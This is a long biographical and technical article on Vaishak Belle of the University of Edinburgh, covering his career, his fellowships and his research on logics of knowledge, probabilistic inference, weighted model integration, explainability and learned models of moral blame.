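# Vaishak Belle: career and work in logic and machine learning

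## Education, posts and present role

Vaishak Belle is Reader in Logic and Learning in the School of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh. He works on combining two approaches to AI: formal logic, in which people write down what a system should know, and machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. He received his doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in Germany in 2012, held posts in Toronto and Leuven, and came to Edinburgh on a 2016 fellowship. According to his university staff profile, *Dr Vaishak Belle*, he directs a research lab that has recently turned towards ethics and explainability, meaning methods that let people understand why a system made a decision. He spends 40% of his time as Director of Research and Innovation at the Bayes Centre, the University's innovation hub for data science and AI.

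### Writing knowledge down and learning it from data

Belle trained in knowledge representation, the branch of AI in which researchers write down what a system knows in a formal language, called a knowledge base, so that the system can draw conclusions from it. *Multiagent Only Knowing in Dynamic Systems* (2014), which Belle wrote with Gerhard Lakemeyer, a computer scientist at Aachen, introduces the subject with a telephone call. An agent, here any program or robot that acts, needs a number before it can call someone. If the number is missing from its knowledge base, it should look in the directory first, so it has to be able to work out that it does not know something. This is hard because a designer writes down some facts and leaves many others unsaid.

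Logicians handle this with possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, and an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. In Belle and Lakemeyer's example, an agent knows only that the number 1234 belongs to A or to B. If we consider only who has the number, there are four worlds, since A and B each either have it or don't. The agent's information rules out the world in which neither has it. That leaves three worlds, in which A alone has the number, B alone has it, or they share it.

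Somebody has the number in all three worlds, so the agent knows that somebody does. "A has the number" is true in only two of them, so the agent does not know it, and the same goes for B. The agent therefore knows that there is an owner without knowing who it is, and nobody had to list what the agent does not know.

The same approach covers actions. If the agent looks up A and finds a different number, it can rule out the two worlds in which A has 1234. In the remaining world 1234 is B's number, so the agent now knows whose it is. Belle and Lakemeyer's own example is a robot with a sensor for fragile objects. The robot does not know at first that a certain object is fragile, but it does after using the sensor, because the reading rules out every world inconsistent with it.

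Belle and Lakemeyer use "knowledge" interchangeably with "belief" and do not require it to be true, so an agent with a false sentence in its knowledge base will "know" that sentence and whatever follows from it.

A machine-learning system learns from examples instead of relying on someone to write the sentence about A and B. A programmer supplies, say, several thousand records of past calls, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those examples. The trained model may then output that 1234 is probably A's. The great attraction of learning is that it can do this from messy records for which no one could have written clean rules. But the answer rests on regularities in the records, and the model need not contain any sentence that a person could read or correct. In the knowledge base, by contrast, each conclusion follows from sentences that a person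 can inspect, and one new sentence (A and B have swapped phones) changes every conclusion that depends on it. However, somebody has to write the sentences, and a bare "A or B" cannot express that A is the more likely owner.

One way to combine the two is to use logic to determine which worlds are possible and data to give each world a weight. Suppose past data suggest a weight of 0.6 for the world where A alone has the number, 0.3 for the world where B alone has it and 0.1 for the world where they share it. The probability that A has the number is the sum of the weights of the worlds where that is true, which is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Much of Belle's research develops this step for settings with far too many worlds to list.

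According to *Dr. Vaishak Belle*, an earlier profile from the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, he is motivated by the need to add structured, commonsense knowledge to learning and perception, so that AI systems learn more accurate models of the world and learn them faster. The profile also mentions systems that can explain their decisions and keep working when the description of a problem changes.

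### Degrees and early posts

Belle's homepage lists a Laurea Specialistica (then the Italian master's-level degree) and an MSc, both from 2008, and a PhD from 2012. It doesn't state which university awarded which degree, but his biographies name Trento and Aachen among his former universities, so the Laurea presumably came from Trento and the MSc from Aachen. The biographies don't mention a first degree. His separate list of honours includes earlier awards, a Melton Foundation fellowship in 2002 and an "EUMI" scholarship in 2005.

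In 2008, Belle finished two degrees and was on the Aachen team in RoboCup@Home, a competition for robots that do household tasks. The team won the league at the RoboCup German Open and came second at the international event. His later theoretical papers deal with similar problems. For example, Belle and Lakemeyer write about robots that coordinate deliveries between rooms and have to reason about what the other robot knows.

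Also in 2008 he won a scholarship from a graduate school of the DFG, Germany's main public funder of research. He lists it as GK 643, with GK short for *Graduiertenkolleg*, a programme that supports a group of doctoral students working on related subjects. In 2010 he received a scholarship from the Bonn-Aachen International Center. By then he was publishing with Lakemeyer on how to describe everything that several agents know, including what they know about one another. The two presented a first version of their 2014 article at the AAAI conference in Atlanta in July 2010. He received his doctorate in 2012.

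The order of his posts over the next four years is fairly clear, but the exact dates are not. The best evidence for Toronto is the 2014 article, which gives a University of Toronto address for Belle. He and Lakemeyer submitted it in September 2013 and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in February 2014, so he was in Toronto at some point in those months, but it doesn't show when he arrived or left. The evidence for Leuven is a postdoctoral fellowship from the FWO, the research foundation of Flanders, which he lists under 2015. He may well have been at KU Leuven before that on other funding. His biographies list his former universities as Leuven, Toronto, Aachen and Trento, which fits the order the other evidence suggests if the latest post comes first, as it usually does in such lists.

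Belle was in Toronto before Leuven. His whereabouts between his doctorate and September 2013 are uncertain, as is the month he returned to Europe. During these years his research moved from pure logic towards logic with probabilities, and he came to Edinburgh on the strength of that work.

### From Chancellor's Fellow to Reader

Belle lists his Edinburgh Chancellor's Fellowship, a route into a permanent academic job, under 2016. The University of Edinburgh's *Chancellor's Fellowships available*, a call from the School of Mathematics, describes a five-year tenure-track post with a review at the end of the third year. Fellows who pass move to an open-ended contract, and the School expected most to pass. A parallel call for physicists, the University of Edinburgh's *Applications invited for Chancellor's Fellows*, adds that fellows teach and help to develop courses, and that the permanent post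 is normally a lectureship. Belle joined a different school, Informatics, but its terms were probably much the same, since the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics gives his rank in those years as "Chancellor's Fellow/Lecturer".

On that timetable, his review would have fallen around 2019 and the five years would have ended around 2021. His profile and homepage still list him as a Chancellor's Fellow and a Reader, but Reader is his present rank.

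In Britain, Reader is a senior academic rank just below professor. The University of Edinburgh's *A Guide to Academic Promotions (24-25 process)* (2026) places Senior Lecturers and Readers in grade 9 and Professors in grade 10. A lecturer seeking promotion to grade 9 can apply for the title of Reader in the same round or at any time afterwards. Candidates normally present evidence from at least two of four areas: research, education, knowledge exchange (work with business, government or the public) and leadership. Assessors nominated by the head of school give their opinion, and panels of academics consider the case.

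The University of Edinburgh has changed what the title of Reader means during Belle's time there. Until the academic year 2017–18, it awarded the title for research alone. According to the University's *Reward and Promotion* (2024), a readership is now a step from Senior Lecturer towards Professor, open to people with any mixture of research, teaching and other contributions. Under the same guidance, staff are not promoted for length of service.

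The date when Belle became a Reader is less clear. In October 2024, his School of Informatics page, the University of Edinburgh's *Mr Vaishak Belle* (2024), listed his full title as "Reader in Logic and Learning". He probably held the rank some time earlier, because his homepage also gives it and the newest papers there date from 2022.

He does not appear to have been promoted since. His page on the University of Edinburgh's research portal, *Vaishak Belle*, lists him as Reader in Logic and Learning in the Artificial Intelligence and its Applications Institute, one of the research institutes in Informatics. The Bayes Centre's *Current News*, which runs to 22 September 2026, has no notice of a promotion and calls him "Dr Vaishak Belle" in its items from March of that year. A promotion in autumn 2026 is unlikely in any case, because Edinburgh sends out the details of each round in September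 and schools normally allow six weeks for applications, so the panels would still have been ahead for a candidate that autumn. Some websites and event programmes use "professor" loosely, but on this evidence the title would be wrong for Belle, who holds no chair.

### The Bayes Centre

Belle's other post, at the Bayes Centre, takes up the equivalent of two days in a five-day week. The centre brings researchers, students and companies together in one place and aims to turn work in AI and data science into things that businesses and public bodies can use. The companies it connects with academics include global firms and early-stage start-ups (Bayes Centre, 2024). According to its *collaborative research* page, the centre also coordinates the University's dealings with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, through the network of universities that the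 institute runs.

The centre's 2026 programme included presentations in June by a group of Data-Driven Innovation Fellows, university researchers who hoped to put their ideas to use. Their projects covered subjects from wildfires to women's health. In September the centre announced the tenth intake of its AI Accelerator, a scheme for growing companies whose business depends on AI. That month it also held an "AIMday", where companies and public organisations brought problems with data and AI to academics.

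Belle is responsible for research and innovation at the Bayes Centre. His title can be confused with that of the overall Director, a separate post that the statistician Ruth King took over from Michael Rovatsos in August 2023, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Bayes Centre welcomes Professor Ruth King as its new Director*.

The University's profile gives the share of his time but doesn't list his duties, so his activities are the best guide to the job. In social media posts from the autumn, Belle (2025) invited people to the centre's "Lightning talks" on 22 October and encouraged organisations with a research question to take on a master's student's project. In November he spoke at an IBM evening event that included a fireside chat and a debate, and visited the National Robotarium to talk about starting robotics companies. Later that month the centre announced that the University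 had partnered with IBM on AI. The posts don't show that Belle negotiated that arrangement, but meeting such firms is plainly part of the work.

His role also seems to include writing for a general audience. In March 2026 the centre published two pieces by him on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. *The reality of Generative AI* covers what the technology had achieved and where it fell short, and the sequel, *Beyond Large Language Models*, discusses systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The centre published the first under his directorial title, so his administrative post also gives him a platform for a scientific view he has held since long before his appointment.

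### Prizes and totals

Belle won most of his prizes around the time he moved to Edinburgh. He received a silver medal from the Kurt Gödel Society, a learned society for logic, in 2014, and the Microsoft best paper award at UAI, the main conference on uncertainty in AI, in 2015. Papers he co-authored won student prizes from the journal *Machine Learning* in 2015 and 2019. IJCAI, one of the largest general AI conferences, chose him for its Early Career Spotlight in 2017. In 2018 he joined the Young Academy of Scotland, which the Royal Society of Edinburgh founded in 2011 for people in early and middle career. He was one of 53 new members, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Vaishak Belle was selected to become a member of RSE YAS*.

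His University profile credits him with close to 120 peer-reviewed articles and close to £8 million in grants. The grant total includes grants on which he was one of several investigators as well as those he led, so his own group did not have the full sum to spend. The total may also be out of date. His homepage gives the same £8 million alongside an older count of close to 100 articles, so the grant figure did not change when the article count rose by about twenty. The University of Edinburgh's portal also shows a project he leads that began in January 2025 and runs until July 2029.

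## Research on knowledge and probability in Aachen, Toronto and Leuven

Belle's early research built on a logic that Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published in 1990. In Aachen, Belle and Lakemeyer extended this logic from one agent to several. Belle then joined Levesque in Toronto to work on degrees of belief, and later worked in Leuven on methods for calculating probabilities. In all three places, he and his co-authors could define the correct answer to a problem well before they could compute it efficiently.

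### Aachen: all that an agent knows

In Levesque's logic of only-knowing, an agent only-knows a statement if the worlds it considers possible are exactly those where the statement is true. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* (Lakemeyer, 2013) gives the example of an agent whose only information is that George's father is a teacher. George's father is Henry in one of its possible worlds, Ivan in another, and so on for every candidate. As with the owner of the telephone number, the agent knows that someone is a teacher but not who.

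Knowing a statement is weaker than only-knowing it, because the agent may also have ruled out some of the worlds where the statement is true. For example, an agent that knows George's father is a teacher may also have learned that George's father is Henry, and so know who the teacher is. If we're told just that the agent knows George's father is a teacher, we can't conclude anything about what it doesn't know. Only-knowing also requires that the statement be false in every world the agent has ruled out.

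This also gives a simple account of default assumptions. If all an agent knows is that Tweety is a bird and that birds fly unless it knows otherwise, it concludes that Tweety flies. If it then learns that Tweety can't fly, it drops that conclusion.

If Alice believes this is all Bob knows, she should conclude that Bob believes Tweety flies. It took logicians about twenty years to get this seemingly small step right. With a single agent, a possibility is just a world, but for Alice it also has to include what Bob believes, and Bob may have beliefs about Alice. Plain knowledge is still fairly easy to model, because the model needs only the possibilities that Alice considers. Only-knowing also depends on the ones she has ruled out, so the model has to contain every possibility.

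Lakemeyer's 1993 logic of multi-agent only-knowing could not represent some states of knowledge. In it, Alice could never be in the position where all she knows is that some fact is not all that Bob knows. Yet, as Belle and Lakemeyer point out in *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010), Bob could honestly tell her that the fact is not all he knows.

Lakemeyer and the logician Joseph Halpern repaired this fault in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, which Belle and Lakemeyer cite as a 2001 article, but the repair was awkward. It required a new operator meaning "this sentence is valid" (true in every model) and extra axioms to govern it. It also built possibilities out of maximally consistent sets of sentences, which would become contradictory if any other sentence were added. Whether a set is consistent depends on the axioms, so the semantics could not independently explain what the axioms mean.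 The language also had no way to say "someone", so it couldn't express the example about George's father. Halpern and Lakemeyer left open whether a more natural semantics existed.

Belle and Lakemeyer found one by building up beliefs in levels. At depth 1, Alice's state of mind is a set of worlds. At depth 2 it is a set of pairs, each consisting of a world and a depth-1 state for Bob. At depth 3 the pairs contain depth-2 states for Bob, and so on up to a chosen depth k. At any fixed depth we can specify all the possibilities, so those Alice has ruled out are the ones outside her set. Belle and Lakemeyer, who had objected only to the machinery of the 2001 account, also proved that their logic agrees with it on which sentences are valid, wherever both apply.

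A model of depth k can only interpret sentences nested up to depth k. This is usually not a problem, since we can choose the depth to fit the question. However, it excludes common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This limitation matters because, for example, players of a game normally have common knowledge of its rules.

The number of states also grows extremely fast with depth. With a single fact there are two worlds, and so four sets of worlds. At depth 2 there are eight pairs and 256 sets of pairs. At depth 3 the number of sets is 2 to the power 512, which has 155 digits, so no program could work by listing them.

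Belle and Lakemeyer's 2014 article, which added actions, offers a way to avoid the listing. It uses a version of the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In one of its examples, A and B each receive a card from a numbered deck. With three cards, there are six possible deals. If A reads her card and it is a 1, she is left with two possible deals. B has watched her read it but hasn't seen the number, so he still considers all six deals possible. In each of the six, A has narrowed the possibilities to two, so B knows that A knows her card, but he doesn't know which card it is.

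They proved two reduction theorems for questions like these. One turns a question about what agents will know after some actions into a question about what they know at the start. To find out whether A will know that her card is 1 after reading it, we check whether the card is 1 and whether A already knows that if it is 1, then it is 1. The other theorem eliminates references to knowledge. Suppose all an agent knows is that block 2 is smaller than block 1, and that block 3 or block 4 is smaller too. We can replace "the agent knows that x is smaller than block 1" with "x is block 2", since that is the only block it knows to be smaller. The result is a question in ordinary first-order logic, for which theorem-proving programs already exist.

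But that doesn't guarantee that a program will find the answers quickly, or at all. The replacement step sometimes requires the program to confirm that a sentence does not follow from the knowledge base, and no general procedure can always do this in first-order logic. The theorems are best seen as showing that reasoning about other minds doesn't require a new kind of reasoning.

Belle returned to the subject in 2015 in a paper with Guillaume Aucher that uses Kripke structures, the standard models of knowledge, which he and Lakemeyer had avoided. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) looks at computation, specifically model checking, in which a program tests whether a statement holds in one given model instead of proving that it holds in all models.

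### Toronto: how strongly a robot believes something

Only-knowing treats a statement as either known or not known, but a robot with a noisy sensor also needs to know which possibilities are more likely. In 1999 Fahiem Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque added weighted possible worlds to the situation calculus, so that the degree of belief in a statement is the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true. If a robot's distance from a wall could be any whole number of units from 2 to 11, each with weight 0.1, its degree of belief that the distance is below 9 would be 0.7.

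This works only when there are separate values to add up. A real distance can be any number, and under a smooth distribution each exact number has probability zero. In 2013, Belle and Levesque's *Reasoning about Continuous Uncertainty in the Situation Calculus* replaced the sum with an integral. Actions make this difficult because many starting points can lead to the same end point. Suppose the robot moves up to 4 units towards the wall and stops if it gets there. It ends up at distance 0 whether it starts 3 units away or 4. If we integrated over the distances after the move, we would count that end point only once.

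They solved this by always integrating over the starting values. For a single quantity x, in simplified notation, the degree of belief in a statement φ after a sequence of actions α is

$$\mathrm{Bel}(\varphi,\alpha)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\int p(x)\,L(x,\alpha)\,I(x)\,dx$$

Here p(x) is the initial density and L(x, α) is the likelihood of the sensor readings the robot obtained along the way. I(x) is 1 if φ holds after the robot performs the actions starting from x, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is the same integral without I(x), so that the beliefs add up to 1.

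Suppose the robot's initial distance is uniform between 2 and 12 units, with a density of 0.1. After the move, the robot touches the wall if it started between 2 and 4 units away, so its belief that it is touching the wall is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The other 0.8 is spread over distances between 0 and 8, still at a density of 0.1. Its belief that it is within 3 units of the wall is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

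The distribution, smooth at first, now has a lump of probability at one point. This follows from the description of the move, without a separate rule. If the robot then backs away by 4 units, the lump moves with it, and the robot believes to degree 0.2 that it is exactly 4 units from the wall. If it had backed away first and then moved forward, it would never have reached the wall and that belief would be 0. Belle and Levesque use the same framework for sensing, giving the robot a sonar with normally distributed errors. A single reading of 5, taken before the robot moves, raises its belief that the wall is within 9 units from 0.7 to about 0.97.

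Roboticists already had efficient ways to track a position, such as Kalman filters, which require a full initial distribution. The logical approach lets a designer leave some of that distribution open and write down only the known constraints. It also allows questions about any logical combination of quantities. But the 2013 version couldn't handle sensors with only a few possible readings, or actions that might misfire. It also couldn't handle quantities that take arguments, such as a separate position for each of an unlimited number of objects, a problem on which the authors admitted they had "no good ideas".

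The following year, Belle and Levesque described *PREGO*, a working system that handles noisy actions, whose results can differ from what the robot intended. For example, a robot may try to move 3 units and actually move 3.094 without knowing it. PREGO rewrites a question about the robot's later beliefs as an integral over the starting state, then estimates the integral by random sampling. Each noisy action adds a variable to the integral, so a plan with 99 noisy actions needs 100 variables in the one-dimensional robot example.

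In Belle and Levesque's tests, PREGO rewrote questions about a million noisy actions in under seven seconds and took 472 milliseconds to calculate an actual degree of belief after 96 noisy actions. An older method, which had to consider 100 starting positions and three outcomes for every move, needed about 50 minutes for ten moves. The comparison somewhat favors PREGO, because ten moves with three outcomes each give the older method almost six million cases to check. Particle filters, the sampling method common in robotics, would have been a harder test, but Belle and Levesque left that comparison for later. Sampling gives estimates, though, and a long run of precise sensor readings may leave few samples that fit them all.

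Their longer article, *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018), extends the theory to both discrete and continuous noise.

### Leuven: adding up worlds that contain numbers

In Leuven, Belle joined the group of Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist known for combining logic with probability and learning. Researchers there and elsewhere already used weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all the worlds that satisfy a logical formula. The telephone example with weights is a small case. Programs for this had become very good, but they handled only facts that are true or false.

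Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration*, extended the method to numerical quantities in 2015. Andrea Passerini was at the University of Trento and Guy Van den Broeck was a colleague in Leuven. Their definition is

$$\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta,w)=\sum_{M\models\Delta^-}\int_{M^+} w(M)\,dx$$

Δ is the formula that has to hold. To get Δ⁻, we replace each numerical condition in Δ, such as "x is at least 5", with a label that is either true or false. M is any combination of true and false labels that satisfies Δ⁻, and M⁺ is the range of numbers that fits M. For each M, we integrate the weight w(M) over M⁺, and then we add up the results.

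Suppose that b is true with probability 0.3, that x is uniform from 0 to 10, and that b requires x to be at least 5. Let q be the label for "x is at least 5". Three combinations are allowed:

- b and q are both true, with weight 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- b is false and q is true, with weight 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- b and q are both false, with weight 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The total is 0.15 + 0.70 = 0.85. The missing 0.15 belonged to the case where b is true and x is below 5, which the formula forbids. To get the probability of b, we divide the weight where b is true by the total, which gives 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. The requirement has lowered it from 0.3. Because we divide by the total, the weights don't have to be probabilities. In the example Belle and colleagues work through, the total is 101.

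Because the definition separates the logic from the numbers, a standard solver can search for the allowed combinations while other software computes the integrals. Belle and colleagues recommend piecewise polynomial weights, which can closely approximate a bell curve and which software can integrate exactly.

They tried the method on a year of English motorway records, with over seven million entries. In their example, an imaginary commuter near Heathrow wants to get through three junctions in under 1,000 seconds. On a slow morning, the probability that she will is 0.45. It drops to 0.06 if the day is a Friday and she has already spent more than 320 seconds on the first junction. If a colleague then reports that traffic at the last junction is moving at 95 km/h or more, the probability rises to 0.23. The example shows well how flexible the questions can be, but the paper doesn't compare the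 predictions with real journeys.

The main limit is the amount of computation required, because the program computed an integral for every allowed combination. Thirty independent conditions would already give more than a billion combinations, and the integrals become harder to compute as the number of numerical variables grows.

In their prize-winning UAI paper *Hashing-Based Approximate Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains*, Belle, Van den Broeck and Passerini (2015) gave up exact answers to save time. Their program adds random conditions of the form "an odd number of these labels are true". Each condition removes roughly half of the combinations, so ten of them leave about one in a thousand. The program adds up the weights in this sample and scales up the total. It repeats this with new random conditions and takes the median of the results. Supratik Chakraborty and colleagues had developed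 the technique for true-or-false problems, and the paper extended it to problems with numbers.

Unlike many approximations, this one comes with a guarantee. The user chooses how far the answer may be from the true total and how often it may be further off. In the experiments, the answer had to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true total at least 80% of the time. This is quite loose, since any answer from 0.47 to 1.53 would count as a success for a true total of 0.85. A probability is one total divided by another, so if the program estimates both separately, the errors could multiply to a factor of 3.24. These are worst cases, though, and the exact and approximate programs gave the same answers on a small delivery-planning problem.

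In that problem, a van has to visit four motorway service stations and return within an hour, which it manages with a probability of 0.765. Requiring it to visit one station before another hardly changes this. If a package at one of the stations also isn't ready until half an hour after the van sets out, the probability falls to 0.557. The exact program was usually faster on small problems, but it became unusable on large ones, where the approximate program still worked.

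The guarantee on running time counts each logical search and each integral as a single step, though either can be slow. The running time also grows with what Belle and colleagues call the tilt, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In the example with b and x, the tilt is 0.35 / 0.15, or about 2.3, and in their experiments they assumed a limit of 5. A problem that mixes very common cases with very rare ones, as safety questions often do, could have a tilt in the millions.

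Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation that exact answers require. *Hybrid Probabilistic Inference with Logical Constraints* (2019) examines which problems a program can solve efficiently by passing messages between related variables. Passerini's group in Trento worked on the search itself. *SMT-based Weighted Model Integration with Structure Awareness* (Spallitta, Masina and colleagues, 2022) uses the structure of the weights to avoid generating redundant combinations, which saves a good deal of computation. The follow-up, *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (Spallitta, Masina and colleagues, 2023), lets users choose between exact and approximate integration and applies the method to checking whether a probabilistic program treats people fairly. It still describes scaling to complex problems as a challenge.

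## The Edinburgh fellowships, research group and students

When Belle arrived in Edinburgh, he was still looking for faster ways to compute probabilities. Fellowships from the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, supported his research, and he built a group that also worked on ethics and explanation.

### Two fellowships

Belle lists his Turing Faculty Fellowship under 2017. An undated University of Edinburgh notice, *Two CISA Members announced as Turing Fellows*, is probably about the same award. The University of Leeds' *Turing Fellows and Researchers* describes Turing Fellows as established academics who lead joint projects, bring in outside money and share their expertise with the institute's network of universities and companies. That page seems to cover a later version of the scheme, though, and the terms of Belle's award are unclear.

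The fellowship has almost certainly ended. Belle gave the institute as a second address on papers from 2018, 2020 and early 2021, but not on one from November 2021. The Bayes Centre's *Partner News* (2023) announced that the institute was opening a new fellowship scheme that year, and the University of Oxford reported that 51 new fellows started on 1 March 2024. The institute has since changed direction again. It would concentrate on defence, the environment and health, Horton (2025) reported in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*. Belle was still running a seminar series under the Turing name in autumn 2025, so he has kept some connection with the institute.

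The Royal Society's University Research Fellowship gives early-career scientists time and money to build an independent research career. Belle was one of 43 people to receive one in 2019, and he took it up that October, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Vaishak Belle takes up his post as the Royal Society University* (2019). Bournemouth University's *Royal Society University Research Fellowship* (2012) describes older terms, under which the Society paid for five years and fellows could apply for three more. If those terms still applied in 2019, Belle's first five years ended in autumn 2024 and an extension would run until autumn 2027. It is uncertain whether he received an extension. Applicants can now ask for up to £1,907,400 over eight years, according to Fundit's *University Research Fellowship*.

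Belle's project, "Efficient Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logical Models", was about models that combine probabilities with logical statements about objects and relations. He asked whether programs could reason with these models and learn them more efficiently, and whether a prediction about raw data could be translated into terms that a user understands.

Efficiency is hard to achieve because of a trade-off between what a model can express and how fast a program can compute answers from it. If 20 true-or-false facts are independent, 20 numbers describe them completely, and multiplying gives the probability of any combination. But this model can't express that rain makes a traffic jam more likely. A table with a weight for every possible world can express any such connection, but it needs more than a million entries, and each extra fact doubles the number. Tractable models lie between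 these extremes. They organise the calculation so that a program works out each shared part only once, which keeps exact answers fast as long as the model stays small.

The question about translating predictions, which Belle calls abstraction, matters for explaining them. A bank's model might use hundreds of details about a customer's transactions, while the customer thinks about her income and debts. An explanation based on those details could be accurate but useless to her.

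### Students, grants and work with a bank

The most complete list of the group's members is on the Belle Lab page and dates from May 2024, so some have probably left. Daxin Liu was then a postdoctoral researcher under the Royal Society award, working on logics that combine knowledge with probability. Miguel Mendez Lucero and Jonathan Feldstein worked on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Jessica Ciupa was doing a research master's degree on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

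Four doctoral students had already finished. Paulius Dilkas, who worked on model counting, received his PhD in 2022. Andreas Bueff (tractable learning), Giannis Papantonis (causality) and Ionela-Georgiana Mocanu (the theory of how many examples a program needs to learn reliably) followed in 2023.

Belle co-supervised several students, including Feldstein, with James Cheney. The page also lists two of De Raedt's Leuven students who worked on problems that mix numbers with true-or-false facts. Visitors to the group included Yoram Moses of the Technion in Israel, an authority on logics of knowledge, and Brendan Juba of Washington University in St. Louis.

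Much of the group's other funding was for explainability. In 2018 Belle won a First Grant from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) to use logic to make statistical AI more explainable and robust. In 2019 EPSRC funded a project by Belle and Raffaella Calabrese on explaining credit-risk decisions. A grant from UK Research and Innovation's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which ran from 2020 to 2024, supported his work in a research group on the governance and regulation of such systems. Two postdoctoral researchers, Benedicte Legastelois and Xin Du, worked on explainability with partners in that programme. Belle also consulted for the British bank NatWest on explainability.

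Belle and Papantonis wrote the survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) mainly for data scientists in business, who often used one standard tool without knowing the alternatives. Staff at NatWest advised them on how the financial industry uses machine learning. Some models need little explanation. A person can work through a small decision tree by hand, and even in a large one each rule makes sense on its own. Neural networks and large collections of trees are often more accurate but too complicated to follow, so researchers have devised ways to explain their outputs afterwards. One method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single prediction. Another looks for the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as a slightly higher income for someone a bank has refused a loan. Belle and Papantonis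 compared thirteen of these methods by what they can do but didn't test them against one another, so the survey is more useful for choosing what to try than for finding out what works best. A follow-up, *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), covered how to teach the subject.

Two former students now work on AI safety. Lewis Hammond took a master's degree in AI at Edinburgh and is Research Director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond*. An older Belle Lab list names Fazl Barez as a doctoral student whom Belle supervised with Ekaterina Komendantskaya. Barez now leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab at Oxford, where he studies how neural networks work internally, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez*.

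### Measuring blame

As a master's student, Hammond worked with Belle on how a program could judge the blame for a bad outcome. Hammond and Belle (2021), in *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame*, took an existing definition of blameworthiness and showed how a program could learn the necessary probabilities from data. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had published the definition in 2018. It compares what a person did with something else they could have done. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, the degree of blame is

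$$db_N(a,a',\varphi)=\delta\times\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here δ is how much more likely φ is after a than after a′, or zero if it is no more likely. The costs of the two actions are c(a) and c(a′). If the alternative a′ would have cost more, the fraction falls below 1 and reduces the blame. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the overall blame is the highest score.

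In Hammond and Belle's example, Alfred is walking to work and goes back for his umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.5. Going back gives him a 0.5 chance of being late, and he would otherwise be on time, so δ is 0.5. He values being on time at 2 and staying dry at 3. Going back keeps him dry and gives him an even chance of being on time, which is worth 3 + 1 = 4. Walking on gets him there on time with an even chance of staying dry, which is worth 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, or 0.5 less than going back. With N = 2, his blame for being late is 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. With N = 10, it would be 0.475.

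Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did not say where the probabilities would come from. Hammond and Belle's system learns them from records of past decisions and stores them in a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a type of tractable model. A user can also add logical rules, such as "Alfred gets wet only if it rains and he has no umbrella." The diagram gives probability zero to every possible world that breaks a rule, which saves much computation. In one experiment, the rules left 180 of more than eight million possible worlds.

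Blame depends on what an action would cause, but the records used for learning show only what happened alongside it. Hammond and Belle can infer an action's effects from the records if these include whatever influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose Alfred looks out of the window and sees his bus coming. This could affect both whether he goes back and whether he is late, so if nobody records it, the score may be wrong.

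They first tried the system on 100,000 artificial records of decisions about lung cancer patients, most of which followed a recommended strategy. The system recovered the strategy well. If a patient died during diagnosis after the doctor had skipped a risky test, the system assigned the doctor no blame for the death, since skipping the test could only make such a death less likely.

Another experiment used people's answers to a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train is heading for whoever is on the main track, and somebody else is on a side track. Each track could hold one person, five people, a hundred people, a pet, a best friend or the respondent's family, which makes 30 combinations. Respondents could do nothing, flip a switch that works 60% of the time, push whoever is on the side track in front of the train, which works 80% of the time, or sacrifice themselves. The model's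 most likely choice matched the majority's in all 30 cases. However, Hammond and Belle were comparing it with the survey it had learned from, which had only 360 answers, the equivalent of 12 people answering every question.

The blame scores are harder to assess because Hammond and Belle had no human judgments of blame to compare them with. In one case, a hundred people are on the main track, and the people on the side track might be the respondent's family. If the chance that they are the family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for the family's deaths after flipping the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. The blame for letting the hundred die by doing nothing falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them is now more likely to kill the respondent's family. Both changes are in the direction we would expect, but Hammond and Belle could not check much more than that.

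A more basic objection is that someone must still supply the values and choose N. If Alfred values staying dry at 4 instead of 3, his blame drops from 0.375 to 0.25, although his action and the chances of rain and lateness stay the same. The system can instead infer the values from people's choices, assuming that people more often choose what they expect to be better.

In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Hammond and Belle examined this assumption using data from more than 1,000 players of a team-management game. They found no obvious link between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the result. They kept the assumption, suggesting that players might have had too few rounds to learn what worked or might have misreported their strategies. Even if the assumption is true, people's choices can reflect their prejudices, as Hammond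 and Belle acknowledged. Somebody therefore still makes the moral judgment, either by entering the values or by deciding whose choices the system should learn from. Hammond and Belle warned against automating moral decisions without checks.

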